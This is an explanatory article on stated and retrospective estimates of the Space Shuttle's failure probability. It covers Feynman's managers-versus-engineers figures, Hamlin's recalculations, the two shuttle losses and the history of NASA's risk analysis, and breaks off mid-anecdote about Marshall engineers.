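# Stated and retrospective estimates of the Space Shuttle's failure probability

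## The Space Shuttle, its two losses and what a failure probability measures

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that NASA, the American space agency, used to carry crews and cargo into orbit. Columbia made the first flight on April 12, 1981, and Atlantis the last in July 2011, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012); CBS News' *Space shuttle* gives a total of 135 flights. Two of them, or one in every 67.5, ended with the loss of the vehicle and everyone aboard. Challenger broke apart during its climb in January 1986, and Columbia during its return in February 2003.

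The people who ran and built the Shuttle never agreed on how likely the loss of a Shuttle was. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 report of the presidential commission on Challenger, found estimates from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. A NASA analyst, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, later recalculated the risk of the early flights using lessons from both accidents and 30 years of flying. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reprints the results: 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to Challenger. The managers' figure is about ten thousand times lower than these.

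All of these numbers are failure probabilities, the chance that one flight ends with the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Managers, engineers or analysts gave the stated estimates at the time of the flights, and Hamlin later calculated the retrospective estimates for the same flights.

### The vehicle

The crew rode in the orbiter, which Feynman (1987) told a lecture audience looks "something like an airplane". Its three main engines, at the tail, burned liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen for about eight and a half minutes, until the Shuttle reached orbital speed. The orbiter drew these propellants from the much larger external tank. The tank also supported the whole assembly, since the orbiter and both boosters were attached to it. Insulating foam covered the tank to keep heat out of the very cold propellants and to limit ice on the launch pad.

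The orbiter had a heat shield for re-entry. Tiles covered most of the surface that faced the heat, and the front edges of the wings, which got hottest, had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, heat-resistant composite. The wing behind the shield was ordinary aluminium.

Two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank, helped lift the Shuttle for the first two minutes and then dropped into the sea, where ships recovered them for reuse. Each booster arrived at the launch site in segments, which crews connected there at the field joints. The lower rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a slot on the rim of the segment below (the clevis). Two O-rings, rubber seals about a quarter of an inch thick and some 37 feet around, had to keep the burning gas inside. The second ring backed up the first, and a heat-resistant putty filled the space in front of them.

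The joint's designers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the pressure inside the rocket to squash the rings tight. But the joint was about three times as thick as the booster wall, so under pressure the wall bowed outward and the joint opened slightly. Engineers discovered this movement, which they called joint rotation, before the Shuttle ever flew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put the opening at up to 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 at the second, nearly all of it within six tenths of a second of ignition. If the rubber did not spring back fast enough to fill the gap as it opened, hot gas could burn part of the ring away (erosion) or get past it (blow-by).

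Whether a vehicle failure would also kill the crew depended on the means of escape, and there were few. The same Presidential Commission described them in a chapter on other safety matters. If one main engine failed, the Shuttle could still reach a runway or an orbit. If two or three failed in the first five or six minutes, it would come down in the ocean, and the astronauts and engineers who had studied that case did not expect anyone to survive the impact. The system had no means of detecting that a booster was about to fail or of getting the orbiter away from it. The flight software included a fast separation sequence that took about three seconds instead of the usual eighteen, but analysis showed that if the boosters were still thrusting, the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently.

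The first four Shuttle flights had crews of two and carried ejection seats. The seats would have protected the crew well during the descent but poorly during the climb, when the crew would have ejected into the exhaust plumes. NASA removed them for later flights, which had larger crews than the seats could serve. It considered other escape systems but rejected them for their weight, cost and limited usefulness, and relied on the boosters working. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) contrasts the Shuttle with the later Orion capsule, whose crew sits above the tanks and engines and has a launch escape system.

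### The losses

Challenger lifted off on January 28, 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The air temperature was 36 degrees Fahrenheit (2 Celsius), 15 degrees Fahrenheit below the next coldest launch. The Presidential Commission estimated that the coldest point of the lowest field joint on the right booster was about 28 degrees. Cold rubber recovers its shape slowly, and an O-ring at 75 degrees is five times as responsive as one at 30. The rings in that joint probably did not spring back fast enough to fill the gap as it opened. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from the joint in the first two and a half seconds. The leak then either stopped or became too small to see, perhaps because combustion debris had plugged it. A flame appeared at about 58 seconds and burned into the external tank, which gave way at 73 seconds. Challenger, by then travelling faster than sound, broke up under aerodynamic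 forces that, according to CBS News, it was never designed to withstand. The main engines had run normally until their fuel supply collapsed. The Commission blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to temperature and several other conditions, including the reuse of the segments.

Columbia was also fatally damaged during launch, but the damage destroyed it only on its return, on February 1, 2003, at the end of the 113th shuttle flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* traces the loss to a piece of foam that broke off the external tank 81.7 seconds after liftoff and struck the front edge of the left wing at the eighth carbon panel. The foam, which weighed 1.7 pounds according to the Congressional Research Service's *NASA's Space Shuttle Columbia*, opened a breach in the heat shield. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the breach and gradually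 melted the wing's aluminium structure until the orbiter went out of control, the wing failed and the orbiter broke up. The crew could not have survived at that speed and altitude.

In both accidents, one part of the vehicle fatally damaged another. In the first, a booster leak burned into the tank, and in the second, foam from the tank made a hole in the wing. Benjamin and colleagues point out that tests of single subsystems tend to miss sequences of this kind. Tests of the complete vehicle under flight conditions can reveal them, but repeating those tests often enough to demonstrate a low failure probability would cost too much. Any estimate for the Shuttle therefore had to come mostly from sources other than testing.

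### What the number refers to

The 1 in 67.5 is an observed frequency, the number of losses divided by the number of flights. It is an imprecise estimate of the underlying risk because it rests on two events. If every flight had carried a failure probability of 1 in 200, there would still have been about a 15% chance of two or more losses in 135 flights. If the probability had been 1 in 30, there would have been about a 17% chance of two or fewer. The observed frequency also changed widely during the programme. It was 1 in 25 after Challenger, had fallen to 1 in 112 just before Columbia's last flight, and rose to 1 in 56.5 when that flight failed.

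The managers' 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100 are degrees of belief rather than frequencies. They express how strongly someone expects a flight to fail, given what they know. A person can hold such a belief before the first launch, when there are no flights to count, and two people with different information can hold different ones without either making an arithmetic mistake. Some degrees of belief are still more accurate than others. If someone gives a probability of 1 in 100 to each of many separate events, about one in a hundred of those events should happen. A loss is a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers', so each loss is strong evidence against the managers' figure. If 1 in 100,000 had been right for every flight, the chance of losing two Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

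Feynman turned the managers' belief into a frequency to show what it implied. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. With daily launches, it would expect to lose one about every 100 days at 1 in 100, and about every ten days at 1 in 10.

The Shuttle kept changing, whereas his picture assumes a machine that stays the same for 300 years. Benjamin and colleagues read the retrospective estimates as showing that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, and that a later change in how workers applied foam to the tank raised it by about 80%, because more debris then struck the orbiter. Hamlin found that the risk moved in steps and sometimes rose, for instance when the programme gave up safety margin for performance. A failure probability therefore applies to one vehicle in one condition. It is how often that vehicle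 would fail if one could launch it repeatedly in exactly the condition it was in on the day, which is impossible.

When a failure probability can't be measured by trial, analysts usually estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the sequences of events that could end in an accident, give each a probability, and add these up to a total for the system. The total leaves out any sequence that nobody has thought of. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, observe that PRAs typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and use have removed many of its early faults, and that new launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than PRAs predicted.

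Because the Shuttle changed over time, 1 in 67.5 is at best a rough average of the different risks of 135 flights. It matches neither the figure of 1 in 10 for the early years nor the figure of 1 in 90 for STS-133, the third-last flight. Orr (2015) quotes the STS-133 figure from Hamlin's paper in a presentation on the Shuttle's flight software.

Small risks per flight also add up, faster than the single figure might suggest. If each flight has the same failure probability *p*, and the flights are independent of one another, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 100 and *n* at 100 this comes to 63%. Over the 135 flights that the Shuttle made it comes to 74%. Another way to see it is to ask how many flights it takes before a loss is as likely as not: 7 at a risk of 1 in 10, 69 at 1 in 100, and about 69,000 at 1 in 100,000. A programme that accepts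 1 in 100 and plans for many years of flying should plan for losing a vehicle. (For a machine that changes, one multiplies together the separate survival chances, one per flight, in place of the power.)

The formula needs care when the probability is a degree of belief. Suppose an engineer thinks a certain joint is equally likely to be bad, which would make the risk 1 in 50 on every flight, or sound, which would make it negligible. The engineer should then put the risk for the next flight at 1 in 100. But the chance of at least one loss in 100 flights is about 43%, not the 63% the formula gives, because all the flights share the same joint. Each flight also gives the engineer evidence about the joint, since a bad one is more likely to cause trouble, and an analyst who treats the flights as independent ignores that evidence.

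Failure estimates also depend on which event they refer to. During the first four flights, an accident could in principle destroy the vehicle and spare the crew. Hamlin's estimate is for the loss of both. Orr quotes one of the accident sequences behind the 1 in 12 estimate for the first flight, in which a software error occurs during the climb and the ejection seats then fail to save the crew. For most failures on the later flights, the distinction makes little difference.

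Feynman reports that NASA management put the probability of a mission failure due to the main engines alone at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. Management also gave 1 in 100,000 for the whole Shuttle. Management's two figures are hard to reconcile, because together they leave almost no risk for the boosters, the tank, the heat shield or anything else.

Press accounts of the 2011 work also differ slightly from the paper. Westgard, in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a *Florida Today* report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, while Hamlin gives 1 in 12 for the first. Both give 1 in 10 for Challenger's last flight.

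| Figure | Who gave it | When | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management, reported by Feynman | Reported 1986 | Loss of vehicle and human life, one flight |
| About 1 in 100 | Working engineers, reported by Feynman | Reported 1986 | Loss of vehicle and human life, one flight |
| 1 in 300 | Marshall engineers, reported by Feynman | Reported 1986 | Mission failure due to the main engines |
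| 1 in 12 | Hamlin | 2011 | Loss of crew and vehicle, first flight (1981) |
| 1 in 10 | Hamlin | 2011 | Loss of crew and vehicle, Challenger's last flight (1986) |
| 1 in 90 | Hamlin, quoted by Orr | 2011 | Loss of crew and vehicle, STS-133 (2011) |
| 1 in 67.5 | Flight record: 2 losses in 135 flights | 1981–2011 | Loss of crew and vehicle, average per flight |

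## How NASA managers came to state 1 in 100,000

NASA's distrust of failure probabilities went back to the Apollo moon programme of the 1960s. The agency hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home safely, and the answer was less than 5%. The NASA Administrator judged that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and ended the work. Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer in the Apollo years, recounted this in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) and said that afterwards "we studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment.

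Cohen was recalling events from some two decades earlier. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer at the time of the Challenger accident, gave a slightly different reason. He told Congress in 1986 that the Apollo estimates were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. It may be true both that the Administrator feared the public's reaction, as in Cohen's account, and that the agency didn't believe the result, as in Silveira's.

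The result was probably too pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that when Apollo's analysts were unsure how often a part would fail, they used a figure from the bad end of the range instead of an average. Caution that seems prudent for one part compounds across a whole mission. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mission needs 100 parts to work and each works 99.7% of the time. The mission then succeeds about 74% of the time, but an analyst who cautiously enters 97% for every part will calculate a 4.8% chance of success.

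Apollo attempted seven landings and made six. If each attempt had really had a 5% chance of success, the probability of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The General Electric figure was badly wrong as a forecast of the missions NASA actually flew.

But the record didn't show that Apollo was safe. A fire on the launch pad killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the moon, and the crew barely got home. Even with a 50% chance of success per attempt, a programme would land at least six times in seven attempts about 6% of the time. Apollo 13 also counted as a failure in the General Electric figure because its crew never landed, so the figure is a poor guide to how often astronauts would die. Apollo lost nobody on its 11 crewed flights, but a programme with a 1 in 10 chance of losing the crew on every flight would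 match that record about 31% of the time.

Fear of failure may also have made Apollo safer. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Harry Jones of NASA's Ames center credits the programme's success to its early awareness of danger, which led to cautious designs and careful operations. If he is right, a pessimistic forecast can help prevent the failures it predicts, so a good record afterwards is weak evidence that the forecast was too pessimistic. NASA nevertheless treated Apollo's record as strong evidence of this. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (Jones, 2018), the agency designed the Shuttle without mathematical risk analysis, assuming that good engineering would make it very safe.

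### The airliner and the budget

The Shuttle's safety goal came from aviation. In 1969 a NASA task group wrote that it was "desirable" for the vehicle to be as safe for crew and passengers as commercial jets were. IEEE Spectrum cites this as part of a wider vision of the Shuttle as a reusable airliner, with astronauts in shirtsleeves and, eventually, schoolteachers and journalists on board. The task group was describing what it wanted, before there was a design whose risk anyone could have estimated.

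NASA soon had a financial reason to present its hopes for the Shuttle as promises. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on Challenger, President Nixon made it clear in March 1970 that the space programme could not expect funding on the scale of Apollo. Congress and the White House budget office were also sceptical of the Shuttle, and the budget office made NASA hire an outside contractor to compare the Shuttle's costs with those of other launchers. The policy scholar John Logsdon, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, says that no earlier space programme had faced an independent economic review, and that this one pushed NASA into proposing a Shuttle that could carry every foreseeable payload, cost less than the alternatives and replace all the expendable rockets.

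That plan needed a very low failure probability. NASA came to aim for 24 flights a year. At that rate, a risk of 1 in 100 per flight would mean losing a vehicle about every four years, and no one could have sold the Shuttle as routine transport. At 1 in 100,000, losses would average about 4,000 years apart. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles and propulsion, said that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" and judged the risk by what they thought acceptable, without verifying it. By the first launch in 1981, NASA was assuring the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

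### Ranking failures without counting them

Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, objected to statistics on principle. He argued that a test shows how a machine behaves under one set of conditions, and that real conditions may differ. He wanted engineers to build up confidence by careful design. He had a point, since a record of launches in warm weather could mislead anyone about a launch in the cold. But doubts about relying on test records don't support a very low failure probability that has no test record behind it.

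NASA's main tool was failure modes and effects analysis. The contractor for each piece of the Shuttle took every part in turn, listed the ways it could fail and traced what each failure would do. Engineers then ranked the parts by the worst case:

- Criticality 1: the failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle.
- Criticality 2: it could end the mission.
- Criticality 3: anything less.

An added R meant the part had a backup. NASA kept a critical items list of parts that didn't meet the design requirements and could threaten the crew, vehicle or mission. The list had 2,369 entries before the Challenger accident and 4,686 after a review that followed it.

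This work helped designers find where a single failure would be fatal and where a backup might help. But the ranks covered only how bad a failure would be, not how often it would happen. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that a Criticality 1 part that almost never fails can be less dangerous than several redundant parts that fail often and tend to fail together. Adding up the ranks also doesn't give the chance of losing a Shuttle.

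NASA's separate hazard analyses had a similar gap. For each hazard, engineers and managers had to eliminate the cause, control it or accept it, and they could accept it without saying how likely it was. Cohen said NASA calculated probabilities only for individual failures, to justify keeping a part that had no backup.

The choice of method also affected which data NASA kept. Engineers who didn't use failure rates had little reason to record how many hours components ran, and NASA fitted no timers to the Shuttle's components. George Rodney, who headed safety and reliability at NASA after the accident, told IEEE Spectrum that such data were easy to get but expensive, and "a big bookkeeping problem". So when other parts of the government demanded a probability, NASA had few statistics of its own to base it on.

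### Plutonium and the demand for a number

The demand came with Galileo, a spacecraft NASA planned to launch to Jupiter from the Shuttle's cargo bay. Galileo drew its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, and an explosion during launch could scatter some of it. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Asks if Haste Imperiled Nuclear Satellite Safety* (1986) put the load at 69 pounds of plutonium-238. It also cited internal Energy Department documents in which officials projected that an explosion on the pad could conceivably release tens of thousands of curies, a unit of radioactivity. Scientists estimated that inhaling a few millionths of a curie could cause cancer.

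Presidential directive NSC-25 required the President, or the head of the White House science office, to examine the safety of any launch of nuclear material before approving it. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, had to work out the risk in numbers. NASA supplied the accident scenarios for the launch vehicle, and the Energy Department calculated how much plutonium each accident would release and what harm would follow, as the *Space Solar Power Review* (1989) describes. The risk to the public is the probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that it releases plutonium, and then by the harm. This calculation needs a numerical probability of an accident, which a rating such as "Criticality 1" doesn't provide.

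The J. H. Wiggins Company of California made the first of these studies and published it in three volumes between 1979 and 1982. Its analysts began with the record of other solid-fuel rockets, which had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The Space Shuttle Range Safety Ad Hoc Committee, which oversaw the contract, rejected those rates for the Shuttle because the record included motors developed 10 to 20 years earlier. It "decided to assume" a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It then asked for a second value, 1 in 10,000, arguing that the makers had improved the design and manufacture of the boosters so that they could carry people.

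The committee was probably right about the direction. Old designs fail more often, and makers inspect a booster for a crewed vehicle with unusual care. The size of the correction is harder to defend. To get from the historical rates to 1 in 1,000, those improvements would have to prevent at least 94% of the failures, and to get to 1 in 10,000, more than 99%. IEEE Spectrum quotes no data from the committee for either step, and reviewers working for the Air Force later complained that there had been none. The study's overall risk of losing a Shuttle during launch came out between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. (Even that looks generous on the committee's own assumptions, since two boosters at 1 in 1,000 each already come to 1 in 500.)

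In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center published its own analysis for Galileo, which contains the 1 in 100,000 figure. The analysts went through worksheets listing the ways the Shuttle could fail and gave each failure a probability level. They gave level 2 to a fracture in the case of a solid rocket motor or in the joints of the case, and the accident that destroyed Challenger the next year began in one of those joints. A separate table defined level 2 as "remote", meaning "so unlikely, it can be assumed that this hazard will not be experienced", and set it equal to 1 chance in 100,000.

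The analysts had chosen a word, and the table converted it to a number. The resulting figure looks like a measurement, even though an engineer who calls a hazard "remote" may mean 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million, or only that nobody expects it.

The Johnson analysts openly disliked such figures. They said the programme had decided early on not to use probabilities in designing the Shuttle, because verifying them would take an impractical amount of testing. They also said standard failure rates were pessimistic for crewed spacecraft, because the contractors had to meet strict requirements. Feynman found a Johnson report of February 1985 inconsistent, because NASA rejected the record of past rockets as a guide to the boosters but cited the historical success of crewed flights to justify relying on engineering judgment.

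### Silveira's testimony

The review panel never accepted NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000. It settled on 1 in 1,000 for a booster failure, after three professional risk analysts had studied 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member, told two House subcommittees that the panel had raised the difference with NASA several times but "couldn't stretch the historical data" that far. Even the panel's figure was far lower than the failure rates Wiggins had found in the record.

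Silveira testified at the same hearing, on March 4, 1986, five weeks after the accident. He called 1 in 1,000 "probably a little pessimistic". He thought the risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design objective", which is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower. When asked for the number's source, he said that NASA had used engineering judgment in reviewing the design, not a statistical database, "because we didn't feel we had that". He also objected that the risk analysts had ignored advances in rocket design and the safety margins in rockets that carry people.

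### One component or the whole Shuttle

The figures from the time and the later recollections of them do not all refer to the loss of a Shuttle, although in the popular account NASA's managers thought the chance of that was 1 in 100,000.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers of the Wiggins study, 1979–82, quoted by IEEE Spectrum | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Failure of one booster |
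| Johnson Space Center, 1985, quoted by IEEE Spectrum | 1 in 100,000 | Fracture of a booster's motor case or case joints |
| Silveira, March 1986, reported by the Los Angeles Times | 1 in 100,000 | Booster failure, as a design objective |
| NASA management, reported by Feynman in 1986 | 1 in 100,000 | Loss of vehicle and human life |
| Early risk studies, described by Paté-Cornell and Dillon | 1 in several thousand | Loss of vehicle and crew |
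| Bryan O'Connor, 1996, in the Los Angeles Times | 1 in 10,000 | Loss of a Shuttle |

The best-documented uses of 1 in 100,000 concern the boosters. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA's experts gave this value for a booster failure without any formal analysis. NASA required outside analysts to use such opinions as data, but the analysts still estimated the failure probability of the whole Shuttle at one in several thousand, because that estimate had to include everything else that could go wrong.

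The Galileo paperwork is consistent with this. Ernest Johnson's *Light-Weight Radioisotope Heater Unit Safety Analysis Report* (1985), written for the contractor Monsanto, reproduces a table of accident probabilities from the Johnson Space Center. The table lists different kinds of explosion and each phase of the flight separately, because the people studying the plutonium needed to know what sort of blast would hit it and when. It gives no single probability of losing the Shuttle.

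Small probabilities of failure in many parts can add up to a much larger one for the vehicle. Joe Sutter, a former Boeing design chief who served on the Challenger commission, said that a failure in any of several hundred crucial parts could destroy a Shuttle. If there were 500 such parts, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on a given flight, at least one would fail on about 1 flight in 200. The managers could therefore have been right to call each of those failures remote, even though the Shuttle was far more dangerous than an airliner.

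Feynman is the main source for the claim that managers put the probability of losing the vehicle and crew at 1 in 100,000. He attributes the figure to management in general and doesn't name a manager or a document for that total. He probably didn't invent it, since Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that people at NASA often casually quoted figures of 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in a million per flight to express confidence in the agency's work. Some of these figures were for a subsystem and others for an entire mission, so a number that analysts had calculated for one kind of failure could easily have passed into general use.

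In 1996 Bryan O'Connor, a former astronaut who directed Shuttle operations at NASA, said that before Challenger the agency had put the probability of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 10,000. This is the lowest probability in the Wiggins range, which may be its source. If O'Connor is right, NASA had an estimate for the whole Shuttle that was ten times higher than the one in Feynman's appendix, though still about a hundred times lower than the working engineers' figure.

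### An estimate or a goal

Silveira called 1 in 100,000 both the risk and the design objective in one sentence. The Los Angeles Times described it as the minimum level that NASA officials used for safe spaceflight, and reported Silveira's claim that the boosters were built to that level. Feynman noticed the same ambiguity in NASA's argument that, because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

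A manager who assumed that the design process had worked might treat the design goal as an estimate of the actual risk. NASA set strict requirements, the contractors met them, and the agency certified the parts. But the requirements relied largely on safety factors, such as designing a part for a heavier load than anyone expects it to carry. Paté-Cornell and Dillon note that a safety factor has no fixed relation to a failure probability, and that a factor of two may give much less protection in one system than in another. The contractors could therefore have met every requirement without anyone learning whether the boosters would fail once in 100,000 flights or once in 100. NASA could never have flown enough missions to confirm 1 in 100,000, but Feynman pointed out that if the true risk was much higher, a reasonable number of flights would reveal it through troubles and near failures.

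A 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident was a reasonable goal for a vehicle meant to carry civilians such as schoolteachers, but the figure became misleading when NASA presented it to the review panel as the actual probability.

### Money or belief

Feynman suggested two reasons why managers might claim a risk a thousand times lower than his own estimate of about 1%. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" between them and their engineers.

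NASA certainly had a financial motive. The Shuttle had few supporters in Washington in the early 1970s and won backing as a cheap and routine vehicle. If Cohen's story about the Administrator is accurate, the agency had also suppressed an alarming estimate before. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* quotes Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the Challenger decision, as writing that the programme "could not survive public awareness" of how risky the technology was. In the 1980s NASA also had a more immediate reason, because a high accident probability would have made it harder to get approval for Galileo.

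All this shows that a low number was useful to NASA, but not that anyone at the agency reported a lower risk than they believed was true. None of the accounts here identifies a manager who did.

The evidence that managers sincerely believed the figure is more direct. Silveira defended 1 in 100,000 at a hearing after Challenger was lost, when a less optimistic figure would have been easier to defend. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's specifications had never required the Shuttle to survive a booster failure, which makes most sense if the designers expected the boosters to work. NASA also put a teacher, Christa McAuliffe, on board. Vaughan at first suspected misconduct, but she came to think that the managers sincerely believed they were following the rules, and many of them kept defending their decisions after the accident. Her finding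 is about how they handled the O-rings, so it is only indirect evidence that they believed the 1 in 100,000 figure.

Managers could sincerely believe the figure and still be influenced by money. Tischler's remark about desire and reality describes people who had come to believe what the programme needed to be true. Budget pressure can explain the ambitious target, and managers may have assumed they had met it, without checking, because they were confident in the design process.

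Feynman's explanation, a "lack of communication" between managers and their own engineers, fits the case less well. Managers may have heard too little from their engineers, but the outside estimates did reach the top of NASA. Members of the review panel said they had studied booster failure repeatedly since at least 1983, and Silveira knew their figure well enough to argue with it. He rejected it because he distrusted the method, as NASA had since Apollo. Officials from both sides told the House subcommittees that they had disagreed about mathematical judgment, not actual safety. The panel had not yet written its report when Challenger was launched, because the two sides still disagreed.

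## How engineers and outside analysts came to about 1 in 100

The people who put the risk near 1 in 100 started by counting past rocket failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground controllers could destroy it if it was falling onto a city. Senior NASA officials told him to leave the charges off, saying the Shuttle was so safe that this would never happen. They put the chance of a failure at 1 in 100,000. Ullian replied that one rocket in 25 had failed in the past. He estimated the Shuttle's risk at about 1 in 100, which he thought was enough to justify the charges.

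Feynman heard this from Ullian during the Challenger investigation and retold it in his 1987 lecture. He may also have first heard management's figure of 1 in 100,000 for the whole Shuttle second-hand from Ullian, who had argued against it.

### Counting solid rockets

Ullian reviewed the record of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or 1 in 24. With that many failures, chance adds only a little uncertainty to the rate, giving a range of roughly 1 in 20 to 1 in 29. Most of the uncertainty in the Shuttle estimate comes from the adjustments made to this average.

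Feynman describes two adjustments to the historical failure rate of about 1 in 25 in his appendix. The first few flights of a new rocket often expose design errors, which the makers then fix, so 1 in 50 might be a fairer rate for mature rockets. Special care in choosing and inspecting parts might then bring the rate below 1 in 100. He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. He gives no data for either adjustment, so both are judgments, as NASA's own corrections were, but they are much smaller. Together they divide the historical rate by about four, while reaching 1 in 100,000 requires dividing it by about 4,000.

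The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a post-accident review of NASA's methods, also puts the long-run failure rate of mature solid motors at 1 in 50. The figure may come from Feynman, so I would not count it as an independent estimate.

The Shuttle's boosters were also probably not mature in January 1986. Benjamin and colleagues found that a launch vehicle's total risk typically halves over about its first 40 flights. Challenger's launch that month was the Shuttle's 25th flight, and on their curve the risk has fallen by only a little over a third by then.

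Each of these rates is for a single rocket, and the Shuttle had two boosters. At 1 in 50 each, one of them would fail on about 1 flight in 25, and at 1 in 100 each, on about 1 flight in 50. To keep the risk from both boosters to 1 in 100 per flight, each could fail only once in 200 flights, a quarter of the mature rate. If Ullian's 1 in 100 was for the whole Shuttle, he was already assuming that NASA's care made its boosters much more reliable than other mature rockets.

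### The main engines

There was no comparable record of earlier engines from which to estimate the main engines' failure rate. The main engines produced more thrust for their weight than any earlier engine, and Feynman placed them at or beyond the edge of previous engineering experience. He therefore based his estimate on their own running time.

He also had reason to expect unforeseen problems with them. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then single parts such as bearings, and finally the complete engine, so they find most faults while repairs are still cheap. The Shuttle engine's designers put the whole engine together at once, with relatively little testing of the parts. When a turbine blade cracked, they had to look for the cause in a complete and very expensive engine.

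By 1986 the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, in flight and on test stands, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this was equivalent to one serious failure in every 31 missions by a single engine. The rate fell from 1 in 19 in the first half of the running time (13 failures) to 1 in 83 in the second (three failures), as engineers found and fixed the early faults. Feynman thought it reasonable to guess that the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions by a single engine, would bring at least one more surprise, which gave his estimate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

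This guess was generous. The total had risen from 13 failures to 16 as the running time doubled. If it rose by the same proportion at the next doubling, there would be between three and four more failures, a rate of about 1 in 135 per engine per mission.

Feynman didn't triple the 1 in 500 to about 1 in 167 to account for the Shuttle's three engines, because some failures would stay inside one engine and the Shuttle could abort on the other two. He concluded that surprises alone made it hard to put the chance of a mission failure below 1 in 500. Problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved would add to that, so 1 in 500 is a minimum rather than his estimate of the total.

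The test record may still exaggerate the danger in flight. Most of the engines' running time was on the ground, since three engines running for 500 seconds on each of 24 flights comes to 36,000 seconds, about a seventh of the total. Many of the tests used a higher power level than the Shuttle normally used in flight, and a failure that wrecked an engine on a test stand might have ended in a safe shutdown on a mission.

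Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. In the second half of their running time, the engines failed seriously three times in the equivalent of 83 Shuttle flights, or 1 in 28. The last column below shows what share of such failures further repairs or a safe abort would have to prevent for each estimate to be right.

| Who gave the estimate | Mission failure due to the engines | Share of serious failures to prevent |
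|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.97% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 | 91% |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 44% to 72% |

Three failures are too few to give precise shares, but the two lowest estimates are plausible only if almost every fault had been found or made harmless. The engine's record against its other targets gave little reason to believe this. NASA wanted it to last for 55 missions, but technicians had to replace the high-pressure fuel pump after every three or four missions' worth of running and the oxygen pump after every five or six.

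Rocketdyne's estimate of 1 in 10,000 also shows that optimism wasn't confined to managers. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did, and only ten times higher than management did. They probably knew better than anyone which faults they had fixed, but they were judging their own product, and repaired faults are a poor guide to undiscovered ones. According to Feynman, people who worked on the engines kept their fingers crossed on every flight, and when they saw Challenger explode they were sure that an engine had failed. He doesn't say who they were, but their reaction suggests they didn't believe the risk was as low as 1 in 10,000.

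### Slips of paper at Marshall

Feynman got an estimate from Marshall's engineers in person. He had already found that managers and engineers had very different ideas about the boosters, and he wanted to know whether this was also true of the engines. He asked to see a couple of engineers without managers, but the managers came too the next morning and brought a 123-page presentation.

Two hours later they had covered 20 of them. When a middle manager named Lovingood pointed this out, Feynman offered to save time by asking his main question, which was whether the engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Lovingood said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer.

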